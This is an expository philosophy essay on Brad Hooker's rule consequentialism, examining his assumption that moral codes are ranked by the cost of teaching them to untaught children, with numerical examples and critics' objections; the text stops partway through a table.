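# Hooker's new-generation assumption: judging moral codes by the cost of teaching them afresh

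## Rule consequentialism and the internalization of a moral code

Rule consequentialism is the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules of the moral code whose general adoption would have the best consequences. A moral code here means a whole set of moral rules that a society might accept and teach. The theory is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge things by how much good results from them. Most consequentialists take this good to be mainly people's well-being. Those who count only well-being, and count everyone's equally, are utilitarians.

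George Berkeley argued in 1712 that the public good should guide us when we frame moral rules, and that the rules should then guide what we do. The philosopher Brad Hooker, of the University of Reading, set out the leading modern version of this view in his book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), and he returns to the theory and its critics in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (2026).

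### Judging an act and judging a code

Suppose a man owns ten bicycles and rides only two. A woman who has none walks 45 minutes to work. One night she takes his oldest bicycle (assume that asking for it would not have worked). When he notices, he is cross for a day. From then on she gets to work in ten minutes, and nobody else ever hears of the theft. Overall, it does slightly more good than harm.

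An act consequentialist judges the theft by its own results. On the usual version of the view, an act is wrong exactly when the agent could have done something else that produced more good. She could not have, so on this view she did nothing wrong. Most people would say that she did, and a rule consequentialist agrees with them. People who have internalized a rule against stealing live together far better than people who steal whenever it seems to do more good. The best code therefore includes such a rule, and she broke it.

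The rules are still not absolute, because the code in Hooker's *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* (2006) also includes a rule to break other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster. You may take a stranger's car without permission if that is the only way to reach a nuclear power plant in time to switch it off, but not just to avoid a long walk to work.

Act and rule consequentialists differ less than they seem to about how people should make decisions, because hardly any act consequentialist thinks people should routinely calculate the consequences of their acts. Hooker lists the reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003, revised 2023). People often lack the information, gathering it can take more time and effort than the decision is worth, and they make mistakes, many of them in their own favour. They would also find it hard to trust neighbours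 who might rob them whenever a calculation favoured it. So act consequentialists, too, mostly advise people to live by ordinary rules, but they disagree with rule consequentialists about what makes an act wrong.

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, illustrates the disagreement with an example. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, but nobody saw you, and the truth will annoy her and strain your relationship. You follow the rule against lying, as act consequentialists advise, and tell her the truth. By their own standard, you have done the wrong thing, because lying would have had slightly better results. Act consequentialists answer that how to decide, which acts are right and whom to blame are separate questions with separate answers. Hooker grants that this is consistent but finds it extremely counterintuitive. He proposes that the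 rules determine which acts are wrong as well as how people should decide.

### Hooker's formula

According to Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (p. 32), an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules, usually called the ideal code, forbids it. The best code is the one with the highest expected value, in terms of well-being, when "the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" has internalized it. The calculation gives some priority to the well-being of the worst off and includes all the costs of getting the code internalized. If several codes tie, the one closest to conventional morality decides which acts are wrong. Driver (2002), who quotes this formula in a review of the book, calls Hooker's theory the best version of rule consequentialism available.

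Hooker ranks whole codes of rules, so a rule that looks good by itself may still be left out if people already have enough to learn. In his formulation, "everyone everywhere" means that the basic rules are the same for all of humanity. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, take the majority to be a majority of each social and economic group in each society. Both poor and rich people must therefore be able to internalize a rule about giving to the needy at a reasonable cost. Act consequentialists have no such constraint and can recommend different habits to different people. "Each new generation" refers to children who have not yet learned any moral code.

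The expected value of something with uncertain results is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Hooker's illustration, an option with a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3 has an expected value of 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. The probabilities are the ones that the available evidence supports, even if people believe otherwise.

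Hooker prefers expected value to actual value because he ties wrongness closely to blame. He imagines a society that relaxes its rules about sex so that consenting adults can enjoy themselves more. A terrible disease that nobody had predicted then spreads. The stricter rules would have had better results, but it would be ridiculous to blame people for not following them when they had no way of knowing this.

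The priority for the worst off is easiest to see with numbers. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* compares two codes in a society made up of a small, badly off group and a large, better-off one:

| | Group A (10,000 people) | Group B (100,000 people) | Plain total | Total with double weight for group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First code | 1 unit each | 10 units each | 1,010,000 | 1,020,000 |
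| Second code | 8 units each | 9 units each | 980,000 | 1,060,000 |

A utilitarian picks the first code, but someone who gives double weight to the worst off picks the second. Any weight above about 1.43 reverses the order. Hooker includes priority for the worst off with some hesitation, since it departs from strict impartiality, and in the 2006 paper he calls the matter unresolved.

The tie-break in favour of conventional morality is based on the view that social change regularly has unexpected effects, that these are usually bad, and that a bigger change can cause more of them.

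### Why internalization and not compliance

Early rule consequentialists asked what would happen if people complied with a set of rules, whereas Hooker asks what would happen if people internalized it, taking the rules into their consciences. Someone can memorize a rule without being moved by it, and Hooker does not count that as internalization. Paulson (2024), in *Internalizing rules*, summarizes what writers in this tradition usually mean by the term. A person who has internalized a rule against stealing wants to obey it for its own sake, feels guilty after breaking it, disapproves of others who steal and thinks that these reactions are justified. Hooker says that such a person has a conscience "of a certain shape". Paulson objects, fairly, that this lists the signs of internalization without explaining what it is. Still, the list is enough to show why the switch from compliance to internalization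 matters.

One reason is that a code people have internalized has effects besides those of the acts it leads them to perform, and counting only acts of compliance would miss them. If I know that my neighbours would be ashamed to steal from me, I can stop guarding the shed. Some people who have no scruples about stealing will also be deterred because they know what the neighbours would think. The effects can also be bad. If a code forbade parents to take any special interest in their own children, many parents would be distressed before they had done anything to comply, and some could obey only by stifling their affection.

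The other reason is that instilling each rule in people's consciences takes time, attention and effort from both teachers and learners. The work is greater if the rules are numerous or complicated, and greater still if they go against natural inclination. Hooker and Fletcher add that it must be repeated with each generation, because babies are born about as selfish as their parents were.

In the encyclopedia entry, Hooker shows how counting the cost of internalization can change which code is better. Code A is simple and undemanding, and is worth *n* once people have accepted it. Code B is more complicated and demanding, and is worth *n* + 5 once accepted. B is better before the cost of getting each code internalized is counted. That cost is 1 for A and 7 for B, so A comes out better, at *n* − 1 against *n* − 2 for B.

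Much of the theory depends on calculations like this one. For decades its critics argued that it collapses into act consequentialism. Whenever following a rule gives a slightly worse result than breaking it would, they said, a rule consequentialist ought to add an exception, and after enough exceptions the code will permit exactly what an act consequentialist permits. The woman with the bicycle could then appeal to a rule against stealing except from people who own far more than they use. Hooker replies that such a rule would be a bad one for people to internalize, because everyone would be tempted to decide that the exception covers them and owners would be less sure of their property. A code full of such exceptions would also take too much effort to teach. The costs of internalization also limit how much sacrifice for strangers the code can require. Without these costs in the calculation,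 Hooker would lose part of his defence against the collapse objection and his main reason for thinking the theory less demanding than act consequentialism.

### Why about 90 per cent

Hooker puts the "overwhelming majority" at roughly 90 per cent rather than everyone, because real societies include people with weak consciences or none at all, and a usable code has to provide for them. If everyone had fully internalized the rules against assault and theft, and always kept them, there would be nobody to punish. Rules about punishment would then take effort to teach and bring little or no benefit, so the best code would leave them out. The 90 per cent figure is a compromise that accounts for the problems of partial acceptance while keeping the idea that morality is for everyone.

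Michael Ridge objected that any fixed figure, including 90 per cent, is arbitrary, and proposed averaging a code's value over all levels of acceptance. Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, sets out further candidates, among them an average that weights each level by how likely it is. Other rule consequentialists drop the percentage and compare codes by the results of teaching them to everyone. Hooker and Fletcher concede that their reasons do not single out 90 per cent, but reply that the arbitrariness hardly matters if the resulting rules have no implausible implications. Hooker thus thinks the parts of his formula should be tested by the implications of the rules they produce.

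### Fitting the theory to moral convictions

Hooker thinks it would be a mistake to defend rule consequentialism by starting from the claim that morality is for producing good results. Anyone who is not already a consequentialist will reject that premise, and even if believing a theory would have the best results, that would not show the theory to be true.

Hooker starts from moral convictions that people hold with confidence after reflection, such as that torturing someone for fun is wrong or that a small net gain does not excuse a theft. He judges a moral theory by how well it agrees with these convictions and explains them. Philosophers, following John Rawls, call this method the search for reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together. In the introduction to the book (2000), Hooker adds that, other things being roughly equal,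 we are right to prefer a theory that gives morality a single, impartial foundation. A list of familiar duties, like W. D. Ross's, can match the convictions about stealing and lying just as well as rule consequentialism does. Hooker claims that rule consequentialism also supplies one impartial principle underlying those duties, and does so better than its rivals.

Levy, in *How Not to Argue for Rule-consequentialism*, objects that Hooker relies on a narrow form of the method, which leaves out the theories of rationality and human nature that Rawls and others include. Hooker's defence is that those theories are compatible with many moral theories and so cannot decide between them. Driver argues that an act consequentialist can say our conviction about theft formed in ordinary cases, where theft does harm, and is a poor guide to the unusual case where it does not. She concedes that many people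 will find this unsatisfying. The bicycle case therefore supports Hooker only for readers who still think the woman did wrong after hearing this explanation.

Because Hooker does not derive his formula from a command to maximize the good, he can word each clause, including the one about costs, in whatever way gives the most defensible verdicts, provided that he can justify the wording impartially. Code B fell one unit short of Code A because it cost 7 to instil. Had it cost 5, it would have been the ideal code, and some acts that Code A permits would have been wrong. The cost of instilling a code depends on who is learning it and what they already believe, so a rule consequentialist has to decide from what starting point to measure it.

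## What the new-generation assumption counts and what it leaves out

Under his new-generation assumption, Hooker measures the cost of instilling a moral code by asking what it would take to teach it to imagined children who have not yet learned any morality. He uses the same children for every code he compares. He counts the teaching cost, which is the cost to teachers and learners of getting the code into the children's consciences. He leaves out the displacement cost, which is the cost of getting people to give up moral beliefs they already hold.

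In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker calls the cost of getting a code widely internalized a "transition cost". He has the transition begin with untaught children rather than with the society's current morality, which would be the natural starting point. He does this because he does not want unjustified beliefs to affect which code comes out best, and because he wants the same code for every society.

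### The children in the comparison

The imagined children hold no moral code, but they start out strongly inclined to favour themselves and a few other people, and learning each rule takes them some mental effort. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes very young children as the "raw material" of moral education. They mostly want immediate gratification, though they also want to identify with authority figures such as their parents. Moral education has to turn them into people who will sometimes give things up for others.

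Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, stresses that Hooker's learners are ordinary people whose characters can change only so much, not blank slates whom a good enough teacher could turn into saints. If human beings were different, a code fit for saints might be the best one.

Because the result depends so heavily on what the learners are like, Hooker writes in a footnote that *Hooker's Consequentialism and the Depth of Moral Experience* (2009) reproduces, "Assume that new generations are not changed genetically." He adds that genetic engineering would probably change which codes are best. If parents could choose embryos that would grow up caring about strangers nearly as much as about their own families, a rule requiring large sacrifices for strangers would be easy to teach and might belong in the best code. Without this assumption, someone could argue that the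 rule already binds us because some future generation will be able to learn it easily.

A footnote in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* goes further and excludes generations that come after any new development that significantly reduces the cost of internalizing more complex or demanding codes. Such a development could be a drug that made people more patient or a revolution in teaching, as well as a genetic change. "Significantly" is vague and schooling improves gradually, so the footnote draws no sharp line. But it is clear enough that the formula is meant to count the costs of teaching human beings roughly as they are now.

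Moral education also takes years, and children learn different rules at different ages. A four-year-old may learn never to lie, and find out much later that it is all right to lie to a man looking for his intended victim. The two rules conflict, so Hooker has to say which he is assessing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assesses the code that people hold at the end of their moral education. A rule for small children can therefore be too crude for adults without counting against the code. The effort of replacing that rule later is presumably part of the teaching cost, since every child brought up on the code would have to make the change, whatever the rest of society believed.

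### How teaching costs shape the ideal code

Hooker ranks codes by *V* − *T*, where *V* is the expected value of a code once people have accepted it and *T* is its teaching cost. In his example of Codes A and B, moving from A to B adds 5 to *V* but raises *T* from 1 to 7, so A ranks higher. By the same test, a new rule, or a new exception to an old one, belongs in the ideal code only if it adds more to *V* than to *T*.

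This pushes the ideal code towards fewer and simpler rules, because people have trouble learning and remembering a long or intricate code. As Hooker explains in his 2020 chapter, it also pushes the code towards less demanding rules, because people are harder to motivate when a rule demands more. A rule that we must give away everything we do not strictly need is short, and a child could understand it. But the more a rule asks people to sacrifice for strangers, the harder it is to get them to internalize it.

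Hooker pictures a spectrum from complete partiality to complete impartiality. The children start near the partial end. Moving them some way along brings enormous benefits, mainly to other people, but at some point the cost of moving everyone further exceeds the benefit. That cost may include a loss of strong personal concern as well as the effort of teaching. You could make a woman impartial by raising her concern for strangers to the level of her concern for her own children, or by lowering her concern for her children to the level of her concern for strangers. Many utilitarians since Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century have assumed that human nature allows only the second. If they are right, impartial people would care only weakly about anyone. Hooker finds this plausible, but his argument does not depend entirely on it. He thinks that even if people could learn to care strongly about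 everyone, teaching them to would be prohibitively costly. His code therefore requires sacrifices that are significant when added up over a whole life, and leaves anything beyond that optional.

Sauchelli doubts that impartiality is so hard to teach. Novice Buddhists learn that there is no lasting self, a doctrine that may lead them towards a more impartial ethics. People have also learned to accept human sacrifice and to carry out suicide attacks, and it is not clear that teaching them took much effort beyond starting early. These examples show that we can't infer how hard a rule is to teach from how much sacrifice it requires. They are weaker evidence about impartiality, because many novices have chosen a religious life, and a suicide attacker usually dies for a group he belongs to, which is an extreme form of partiality. Hooker needs to know what it would take to get about 90 per cent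 of all people to care about strangers much more than they do now, and nobody has measured that. The difficulty of teaching therefore does favour a less demanding ideal code, but we can only guess by how much.

### Three possible starting points

A question about the cost of instilling a code might concern adults who hold another code, children who hold none, or children who hold none but are growing up among adults who do.

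A change to Hooker's example shows the difference. Suppose Code B costs 5 to teach, instead of Hooker's 7, and the adults in a society already live by Code A. Getting those adults to abandon Code A would cost a further 3. Teaching Code B to children who see their parents and neighbours following Code A every day would add another 2.

| Learners | Costs of instilling Code B | Value of Code A | Value of Code B |
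|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who hold Code A | Teaching (5) and displacement (3) | *n* | *n* − 3 |
| Children with no code, and no rival code around them | Teaching (5) | *n* − 1 | *n* |
| Children with no code, among adults who hold Code A | Teaching (5) and working against the adults' example (2) | *n* − 1 | *n* − 2 |

Code B is the ideal code only if the learners are children with no rival code around them. The adults give Code A an advantage because they don't have to learn it or give anything up for it. If they are the learners, the value of a code depends partly on what people already believed, whereas with untaught children it depends only on the code and on human nature.

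Hooker counts the cost of teaching a moral code to children who have not already been taught a different one. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* he illustrates this choice with a code that requires religious toleration. Suppose the people who have to internalize it grew up believing that members of one religion are greatly superior to everyone else and should get preference for prestigious jobs. Bringing them to a wholehearted belief in religious equality would cost much more than teaching it to children who had never learned otherwise. Hooker says that teaching the children would still have a considerable cost, but past mistakes would not distort it.

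Actual children are in the mixed case. They pick up their parents' attitudes long before anyone deliberately teaches them a moral rule, and Hooker's remark about their wish to identify with their parents suggests this influence is strong. His imagined children are "new" in the sense that they have not yet absorbed such attitudes. He says little about the adults around them, and in the same paper he lists the question of who does the teaching among the objections still to be answered.

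Displacement costs arise only once, when people give up the old code, whereas teaching costs recur with every generation. This follows from Holly Smith's reading in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, which takes Hooker to mean that each generation would teach the ideal code to the next. In the adapted example, Code B is better than Code A by 1 unit in each generation of untaught children, so it would take three generations to make up for a single displacement cost of 3. A rule consequentialist who added up the results over several centuries could therefore count displacement costs and still often choose the same code as Hooker. The two calculations would favour different codes if the old beliefs were extremely hard to shift, or if the better code was only slightly better.

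### The costs inside and outside the calculation

Hooker's calculation includes:

- the effort of teachers and learners, including what it costs learners to act against their inclinations;
- the cost of maintaining and reinforcing the code after people have learned it, which, as Smith notes, Hooker adds later in his book;
- the results of teaching that partly fails.

The method of teaching also affects the cost. Smith points out that a harsher method may get more people to accept a code, but that the harshness makes people worse off. A code that parents could teach only by terrifying their children would therefore have a high cost, even if the lessons were quick.

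Teaching a moral code also has benefits to set against these costs. Hooker mentions the satisfaction teachers may get from their work, and says the learners gain much more. Children who learn self-control, trustworthiness and sensitivity to other people's feelings will probably have far better lives. For some rules, then, learners may gain more than they lose, even before anyone else benefits.

Failures of teaching are harder to quantify. Some people will have weak consciences or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that others will learn rules that differ from the ones their teachers meant to teach. The value of a code depends on what all of these people do.

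Smith gives an example in which the better code depends on what people who reject it do instead. One person accepts the code and another rejects it. The first code requires an act worth 100. The second requires an act worth 90, which is also what a selfish person would do. The prevailing morality requires an act worth 10. Smith always subtracts 5 for the rejecter's guilt, and another 25 for other people's disapproval if the rejecter visibly breaks the code. If the rejecter acts selfishly, the second code has the higher total, 175 to 160. If the rejecter follows the prevailing morality, the first code has the higher total, 80 to 70.

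So existing moral beliefs could affect the choice of code even if nobody counts the cost of displacing them, because some people would go on acting on them. The new-generation assumption gives Hooker a reason to exclude this effect. A child who never held the old morality cannot fall back on it, and the failures he describes are all failures to learn the new code properly. But the assumption does not determine how many of those who fail to learn it would be selfish and how many would follow a garbled version of what they were taught. Smith thinks there is no non-arbitrary way to settle this, and that the problem is fatal to rule utilitarianism unless someone solves it.

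Hooker leaves out everything that happens to adults when they give up a morality. In the case of religious toleration, this would include the work of persuading people that their neighbours are their equals, the distress of those who come to think they have treated others badly all their lives, the anger of those who refuse to change, and quarrels within families where only some have changed their minds. He also leaves out benefits, such as the relief some adults would feel at being rid of a harsh old code. The imagined children never lived under that code, so this relief does not count in favour of the new one.

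Hooker thinks these effects matter. He says in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that it is good to try to make adults more tolerant, and that the benefits can far exceed the costs. A campaigner deciding whether to start a programme against religious discrimination should consider how much resistance it will meet. Hooker claims only that this resistance has no bearing on whether the ideal code forbids religious discrimination. Existing morality also keeps a role in his theory, since he uses it to break ties.

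### What Hooker took from Brandt

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher who worked on rule utilitarianism, included the cost of instilling a code before Hooker did. In 1959 he compared codes by the results of compliance with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with discussing the costs of teaching and internalizing rules in a series of works from 1963 to 1996.

Brandt seems to have measured these costs from a different starting point. *The Utilitarian Ethics of R. B. Brandt* (1993), a review of his collected essays, says he is very clear that the cost of maintaining a code counts. The review adds that he seems to count the cost of establishing it too, because he discusses moral training and describes moral teachers as starting from our current situation. This is an inference, and "our current situation" could refer to many things besides people's existing moral beliefs.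 But teachers who start from the current situation will have to contend with those beliefs, so Brandt probably counted at least some of what Hooker leaves out. Counting this would also have suited his theory, which asks which code is best for the agent's own society, whereas Hooker wants one code for everyone everywhere.

If this reading is right, Hooker took the teaching cost from Brandt and added the restriction to untaught children himself. At least one later rule consequentialist, Tim Mulgan, has adopted a similar restriction. Mulgan compares moral outlooks by what would happen if we tried to teach them to the next generation, and Sauchelli reports that Mulgan's formulation also "sets aside" the cost of changing existing moral beliefs.

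## The argument that unjustified beliefs should not influence the choice of code

Hooker gives two reasons for leaving out displacement costs. The one he calls more important is that counting them would let people's existing moral beliefs affect which code came out best, however unjustified those beliefs were. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a society whose members grew up believing that women should be subservient to men. Hooker says the difficulty these people would have giving up their sexist rules should not count against a proposed non-sexist code, because the sexist rules are unjustifiable.

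His argument has three premises:

1. When a rule consequentialist assesses codes, moral ideas that come from outside rule consequentialism should have no weight, direct or indirect.
2. The belief that women should be subservient to men comes from outside rule consequentialism.
3. Counting the cost of getting people to give up that belief would give it indirect weight.

A rule consequentialist should therefore not count that cost. The same reasoning applies to other moral beliefs that people already hold, so a rule consequentialist should not count the cost of displacing any of them.

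Suppose, with invented numbers, that the non-sexist code is better than the sexist one by 10 units if the learners are untaught children, and that getting the present adults to abandon their sexism would cost 6. The non-sexist code is then still better by 4. But if the adults are more stubborn and the cost is 12, the sexist code comes out ahead by 2. It would then be wrong for a wife to disobey her husband because her neighbours so stubbornly believed it was. As with Codes A and B, a calculation that covered enough generations would favour the better code. But Hooker's objection doesn't depend on which code comes out ahead, because he thinks the neighbours' belief should have no influence on the result at all.

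### Which beliefs the argument excludes

Rule consequentialism is supposed to explain why acts are wrong. If the best code depended partly on what people already thought was wrong, their opinions would be part of the explanation, and a mistaken belief that an act is wrong could help make it wrong. This is a good reason to accept the first premise, at least as it applies to giving those opinions direct weight. No rule consequentialist would count a code's agreement with popular opinion as a merit in itself.

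The second premise needs care because a sexist might defend his code on rule consequentialist grounds, by saying that families are happier when one spouse has authority over the other. The new-generation assumption allows this argument, but he would have to show that untaught children who learned his code would grow up to have better lives, counting the girls' lives equally with the boys'. He can't appeal to the fact that people already believe in the code and would hate to lose it.

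Hooker says that the excluded beliefs have their source in other moral theories, and that the sexist rules are unjustifiable. But a belief can come from another source and still be justified. Most people who think theft is wrong learned this from their parents or their religion, and rule consequentialism endorses the rule anyway. Should the cost of changing their belief count? In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* Hooker excludes justified beliefs too. He says that the present generation may have internalized unjustified taboos, but that "in any case" the moral attitudes people have already learned should not skew the analysis.

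Hooker needs to exclude all existing moral beliefs, not just unjustified ones. To exclude only the unjustified ones, you would have to know which they were. For a rule consequentialist, this means already knowing what the ideal code says, which is what the comparison of codes is supposed to establish.

The example itself may be circular in a similar way. If Hooker's evidence that the sexist rules are unjustifiable is that they would lose a comparison among untaught children, he has relied on the new-generation assumption to defend it. He can avoid this by appealing to his readers' conviction that sexism is wrong, as his method of reflective equilibrium allows. The argument then works like the case of the stolen bicycle. A theory that could make sexism right because it was popular would conflict with something most readers firmly believe.

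In the first premise, Hooker claims only that people holding a belief is no reason to rank a code higher or lower. He does not infer that the belief is false because it came from a religion or a parent, so he avoids the genetic fallacy of dismissing beliefs just because of where they came from. Levy (2008) warns moral theorists against this mistake in *How Not to Argue for Rule-Consequentialism*.

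The third premise is the most doubtful, since we can take account of a belief without giving it any credence. A nurse who knows that a patient is terrified of a vaccine because of a false rumour can set aside extra time for the injection without believing the rumour. Similarly, someone could count the distress of a man who loses his sense of superiority without agreeing that he is superior. Hooker's word "indirect" covers this kind of influence. Whether the influence is objectionable depends on what the calculation is for. The patient's terror bears on how the nurse should spend her afternoon, but not on whether the vaccine is safe. Hooker thinks that ranking codes is like judging the vaccine's safety, because the ranking determines which acts are wrong.

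### Losses of well-being that the ranking leaves out

A consequentialist may find this hard to accept, because consequentialists usually count every loss of well-being, whatever its cause. A sexist's distress at having to change his mind is as real as a child's effort in learning not to hit. In Hooker's own formula, as Driver quotes it, the calculation "includes all costs of getting the code internalized".

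The wording is not a serious problem for Hooker, because his formula is about each new generation internalizing the code, and a new generation has no earlier moral beliefs to give up. "All costs" therefore means all the costs of teaching them the code.

The exclusion is also narrower than it first appears. Men in the sexist society live more comfortably because women serve them. The comparison counts the loss of this comfort against the non-sexist code, since boys raised on that code would also go without the service. It leaves out the resentment of men who have learned to think they are entitled to the service.

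Hooker's main reply, which he gives about religious toleration, is that the distress matters when we assess a campaign to change people's minds, but not when we rank codes. This answers the charge that he is indifferent to the distress, but it doesn't explain why a consequentialist should rank codes by imagining a world in which nobody has to change their mind. Someone who only wanted to produce as much good as possible would have no obvious reason to rank them this way, because any new code has to be introduced among people who already have moral beliefs.

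Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, argues that rule consequentialism is either inconsistent or committed to some ultimate moral value other than good consequences, which would leave it "desperately unmotivated" as a form of consequentialism. A critic could extend this dilemma to displacement costs and argue that Hooker is either inconsistent in ignoring these real losses of well-being or has a non-consequentialist reason for ignoring them.

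Hooker can accept the second description. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* he describes a woman called Sue, whose basic moral motive is to act in ways she can defend impartially, not to maximize the good. She thinks that following impartially justified rules meets this standard, and that rule consequentialism best explains which rules are impartially justified. Her motive gives her a reason to adopt the new-generation assumption, and a maximizer lacks that reason. If a woman in the sexist society asked why she must obey her husband, Sue could hardly defend the rule by saying that the neighbours would be very upset to learn that she need not.

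This is a good answer, but it requires the new-generation assumption to rest on an idea of what we can justify to one another. It gives a person who cares only about total well-being no reason to accept the assumption.

### When the existing code is a good one

Leaving out displacement costs also removes an advantage that good codes would otherwise have. Suppose a society already accepts the equality of women, and someone proposes a sexist code. The people would be appalled, and persuading them would take enormous effort. If displacement costs counted, that effort would be a reason to keep the good code.

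On the whole, Hooker should welcome the loss of this protection. If the non-sexist code is 10 units better for untaught children, it wins by that margin without the protection. Most people who believe in equality also wouldn't want the case for it to depend on how much abandoning it would upset everyone.

The assumption has a less comfortable result when the existing code is decent and another is only slightly better. In the example of Codes A and B, suppose that Code B costs 5 to teach, so that it is the ideal code by one unit. Suppose also that the society lives by Code A, and that Code B differs only in requiring people to do more for their ageing parents. Code B would still be the ideal code if moving the society from A to B cost 100. A son who has done everything that Code A requires, and everything that his parents and neighbours expect, has then acted wrongly, because he has fallen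 short of a code that would be one unit better for people who had never learned either.

This is much harder to believe than the verdict about sexism. We are firmly convinced that women are not subservient to men, whatever anyone else thinks, but few of us are similarly convinced that the son has done wrong.

Levy (2014), in *The Failure of Hooker's Argument for Rule Consequentialism*, argues that the theory's basic idea is unattractive, as becomes clear when we apply its method outside morality. For example, even if a different arrangement of letters would be best for children who had never used a keyboard, you would be foolish to type as if your own keyboard were arranged that way. Levy thinks the idea is attractive as an account of moral reform, so long as we can separate reform from the question of which acts are right or wrong. If he is correct, the new-generation assumption loses most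 of its support. Reformers might rank codes for untaught children when choosing a distant goal, but they could not sensibly decide which changes to make now without considering how hard it would be to change people's minds.

Hooker could reply that a keyboard layout is useful to us largely because we are used to it, whereas familiarity cannot make the subservience of women acceptable. That is true of sexism, but other moral rules are more like keyboard layouts. What counts as a binding promise, or who should look after elderly relatives, may depend a good deal on what people have learned to expect. Hooker might include in the ideal code a rule to respect such expectations when they are harmless, in which case the son may have done nothing wrong. But the more cases this rule covers, the more people's existing beliefs affect what they ought to do.

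### The tie-breaking rule

Existing beliefs also affect the choice of code under Hooker's formula, because closeness to conventional morality breaks ties. Suppose Code B costs 6 to teach. Codes A and B are then both worth *n* − 1, and Code A wins because people already live by it. If the cost falls to 5, Code B wins even though people already live by Code A.

Card suggests in a footnote that the tie-breaker gives some moral value to conformity with our intuitions. He describes the tie-breaker as an appeal to considered convictions, but the formula refers to conventional morality, which can be quite different. In the sexist society, conventional morality requires women to obey men, but a woman who has thought hard about this may be convinced that they should not.

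In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker defends the tie-breaker as a precaution against the unexpected and usually bad effects of social change. If two codes look equally good, the more familiar one is the safer choice.

This reasoning fits awkwardly with the new-generation assumption. If unfamiliar codes tend to have bad effects that we can't identify in advance, a sensible estimate of their value should already allow for this. But then conventional morality would have an advantage in every comparison with an unfamiliar code, not only in ties.

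It is also unclear where the unexpected effects would come from, since a society changes when it moves from one code to another, and Hooker's imagined children have no earlier code to move from. If the upheaval of the move matters, displacement costs seem to matter for the same reason. It would be odd to worry about the unforeseeable effects of social change and ignore the predictable ones, such as the anger of people who have to give up their beliefs.

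Hooker can avoid this problem, as his own example of the unforeseen disease shows. The disease spreads because of what people do under the relaxed rules about sex. It would have spread just as fast among people who had learned those rules as children and had never held any others. So the danger comes from the new code itself, and we prefer a familiar code because we have seen how it works. Anger at having to give up old beliefs is different, because people who had never held those beliefs would not feel it.

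If this reading is right, the tie-breaker does not support counting displacement costs. But it should then favour any code that has been tried, whether or not it is conventional. A code that another country had lived by successfully for centuries would have as good a claim as our own.

Hooker gives conventional morality a larger role than breaking exact ties, which must be rare. Levy reports his reply to the philosopher James Griffin, who doubted that we could know with any certainty which code would do the most good. Hooker largely accepts this, and says that when we can't identify rules that would clearly improve on conventional morality, we should keep to it.

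Uncertainty of this kind is common. People in the sexist society who had never seen men and women live as equals might honestly say they could not tell whether equality would be an improvement, and they would then have to keep their sexist rules for the time being. Hooker can point out that they should go by the available evidence, even if they have failed to appreciate it, and that the unhappiness of the women around them is evidence. Still, although the new-generation assumption keeps existing beliefs from affecting the costs of teaching a code, those beliefs determine what people should do when the evidence is poor.

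### The convictions that test the theory

Hooker's method gives existing beliefs another role. He tests moral theories against the convictions we hold after careful reflection, which most of us acquired long before we heard of rule consequentialism. These convictions therefore help determine which theory we accept, and through it which code. This seems to be the indirect weight that his first premise rules out.

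In his 2020 chapter, Hooker separates the basic principle of rule consequentialism from the argument for accepting it. The principle ranks codes by their consequences, but the argument for it can appeal to convictions that have nothing to do with consequences. Similarly, you might check a new thermometer by seeing whether its readings are higher on days that feel hot, but the readings don't depend on how anybody feels. The first premise applies only to the ranking, so Hooker does not contradict himself. He can also agree with Card that an act gains no consequentialist value by fitting our intuitions, because he uses intuitions only as evidence for the theory.

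The more serious worry is that the evidence may be biased. A thoughtful man in the sexist society might still be certain, after long reflection, that women should obey men. If he finds that Hooker's theory condemns something he is sure is right, he will count this against the theory. Levy complains that methods like Hooker's are very sensitive to the beliefs we start with and tend to preserve them. A wider method could give us reasons to set aside whole groups of beliefs, including those that originate in some people's efforts to dominate others, and the man's belief about women is an obvious candidate.

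Hooker has a partial reply to this man. Levy points out that Hooker requires more of a moral theory than agreement with our convictions. He also wants it to start from attractive general ideas and justify its rules impartially, which lets him side with the theory when it conflicts with common opinion. The man would have to explain, from an impartial point of view, why half of the population should serve the other half. But Levy thinks these requirements are too weak to show that rule consequentialism is the best moral theory, because its main rivals can meet them too.

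To defend the new-generation assumption, Hooker only has to compare two versions of rule consequentialism, one that counts displacement costs and one that doesn't. Both start from the same general ideas, but they differ over whether an unjustified belief can help to make an act right or wrong because the belief is hard to dislodge. Anyone who is confident that it cannot has a good reason to prefer Hooker's version. Even the man in the sexist society might agree, since he thinks his belief is justified. He would then have to defend it by showing that untaught girls and boys would be better off if they learned it.

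## The argument that every society should have the same code

Hooker's other reason for leaving out displacement costs is that counting them could make different codes ideal in different societies. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s. Racist beliefs were more entrenched in Mississippi, so it would have cost more to get people there to accept a non-racist code. If that cost counted, a non-racist code could be ideal for Michigan but not for Mississippi, and a restaurant owner who turned away a Black family would then have acted wrongly only in Michigan. Hooker calls this an "unattractive relativism" and wants a theory that endorses the same code for both states.

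Some invented numbers show how the two codes could differ. Suppose that a non-racist code produces 100 units of well-being per generation, that a racist code produces 60, and that either costs 5 to teach. Two societies have lived by the racist code, but one is much more attached to it. Getting people to give it up would cost 50 in that society and 10 in the other, mildly racist one.

| | Racist code | Non-racist code |
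|---|---|---|
| Deeply racist society, counting displacement | 60 − 5 = 55 | 100 − 5 − 50 = 45 |
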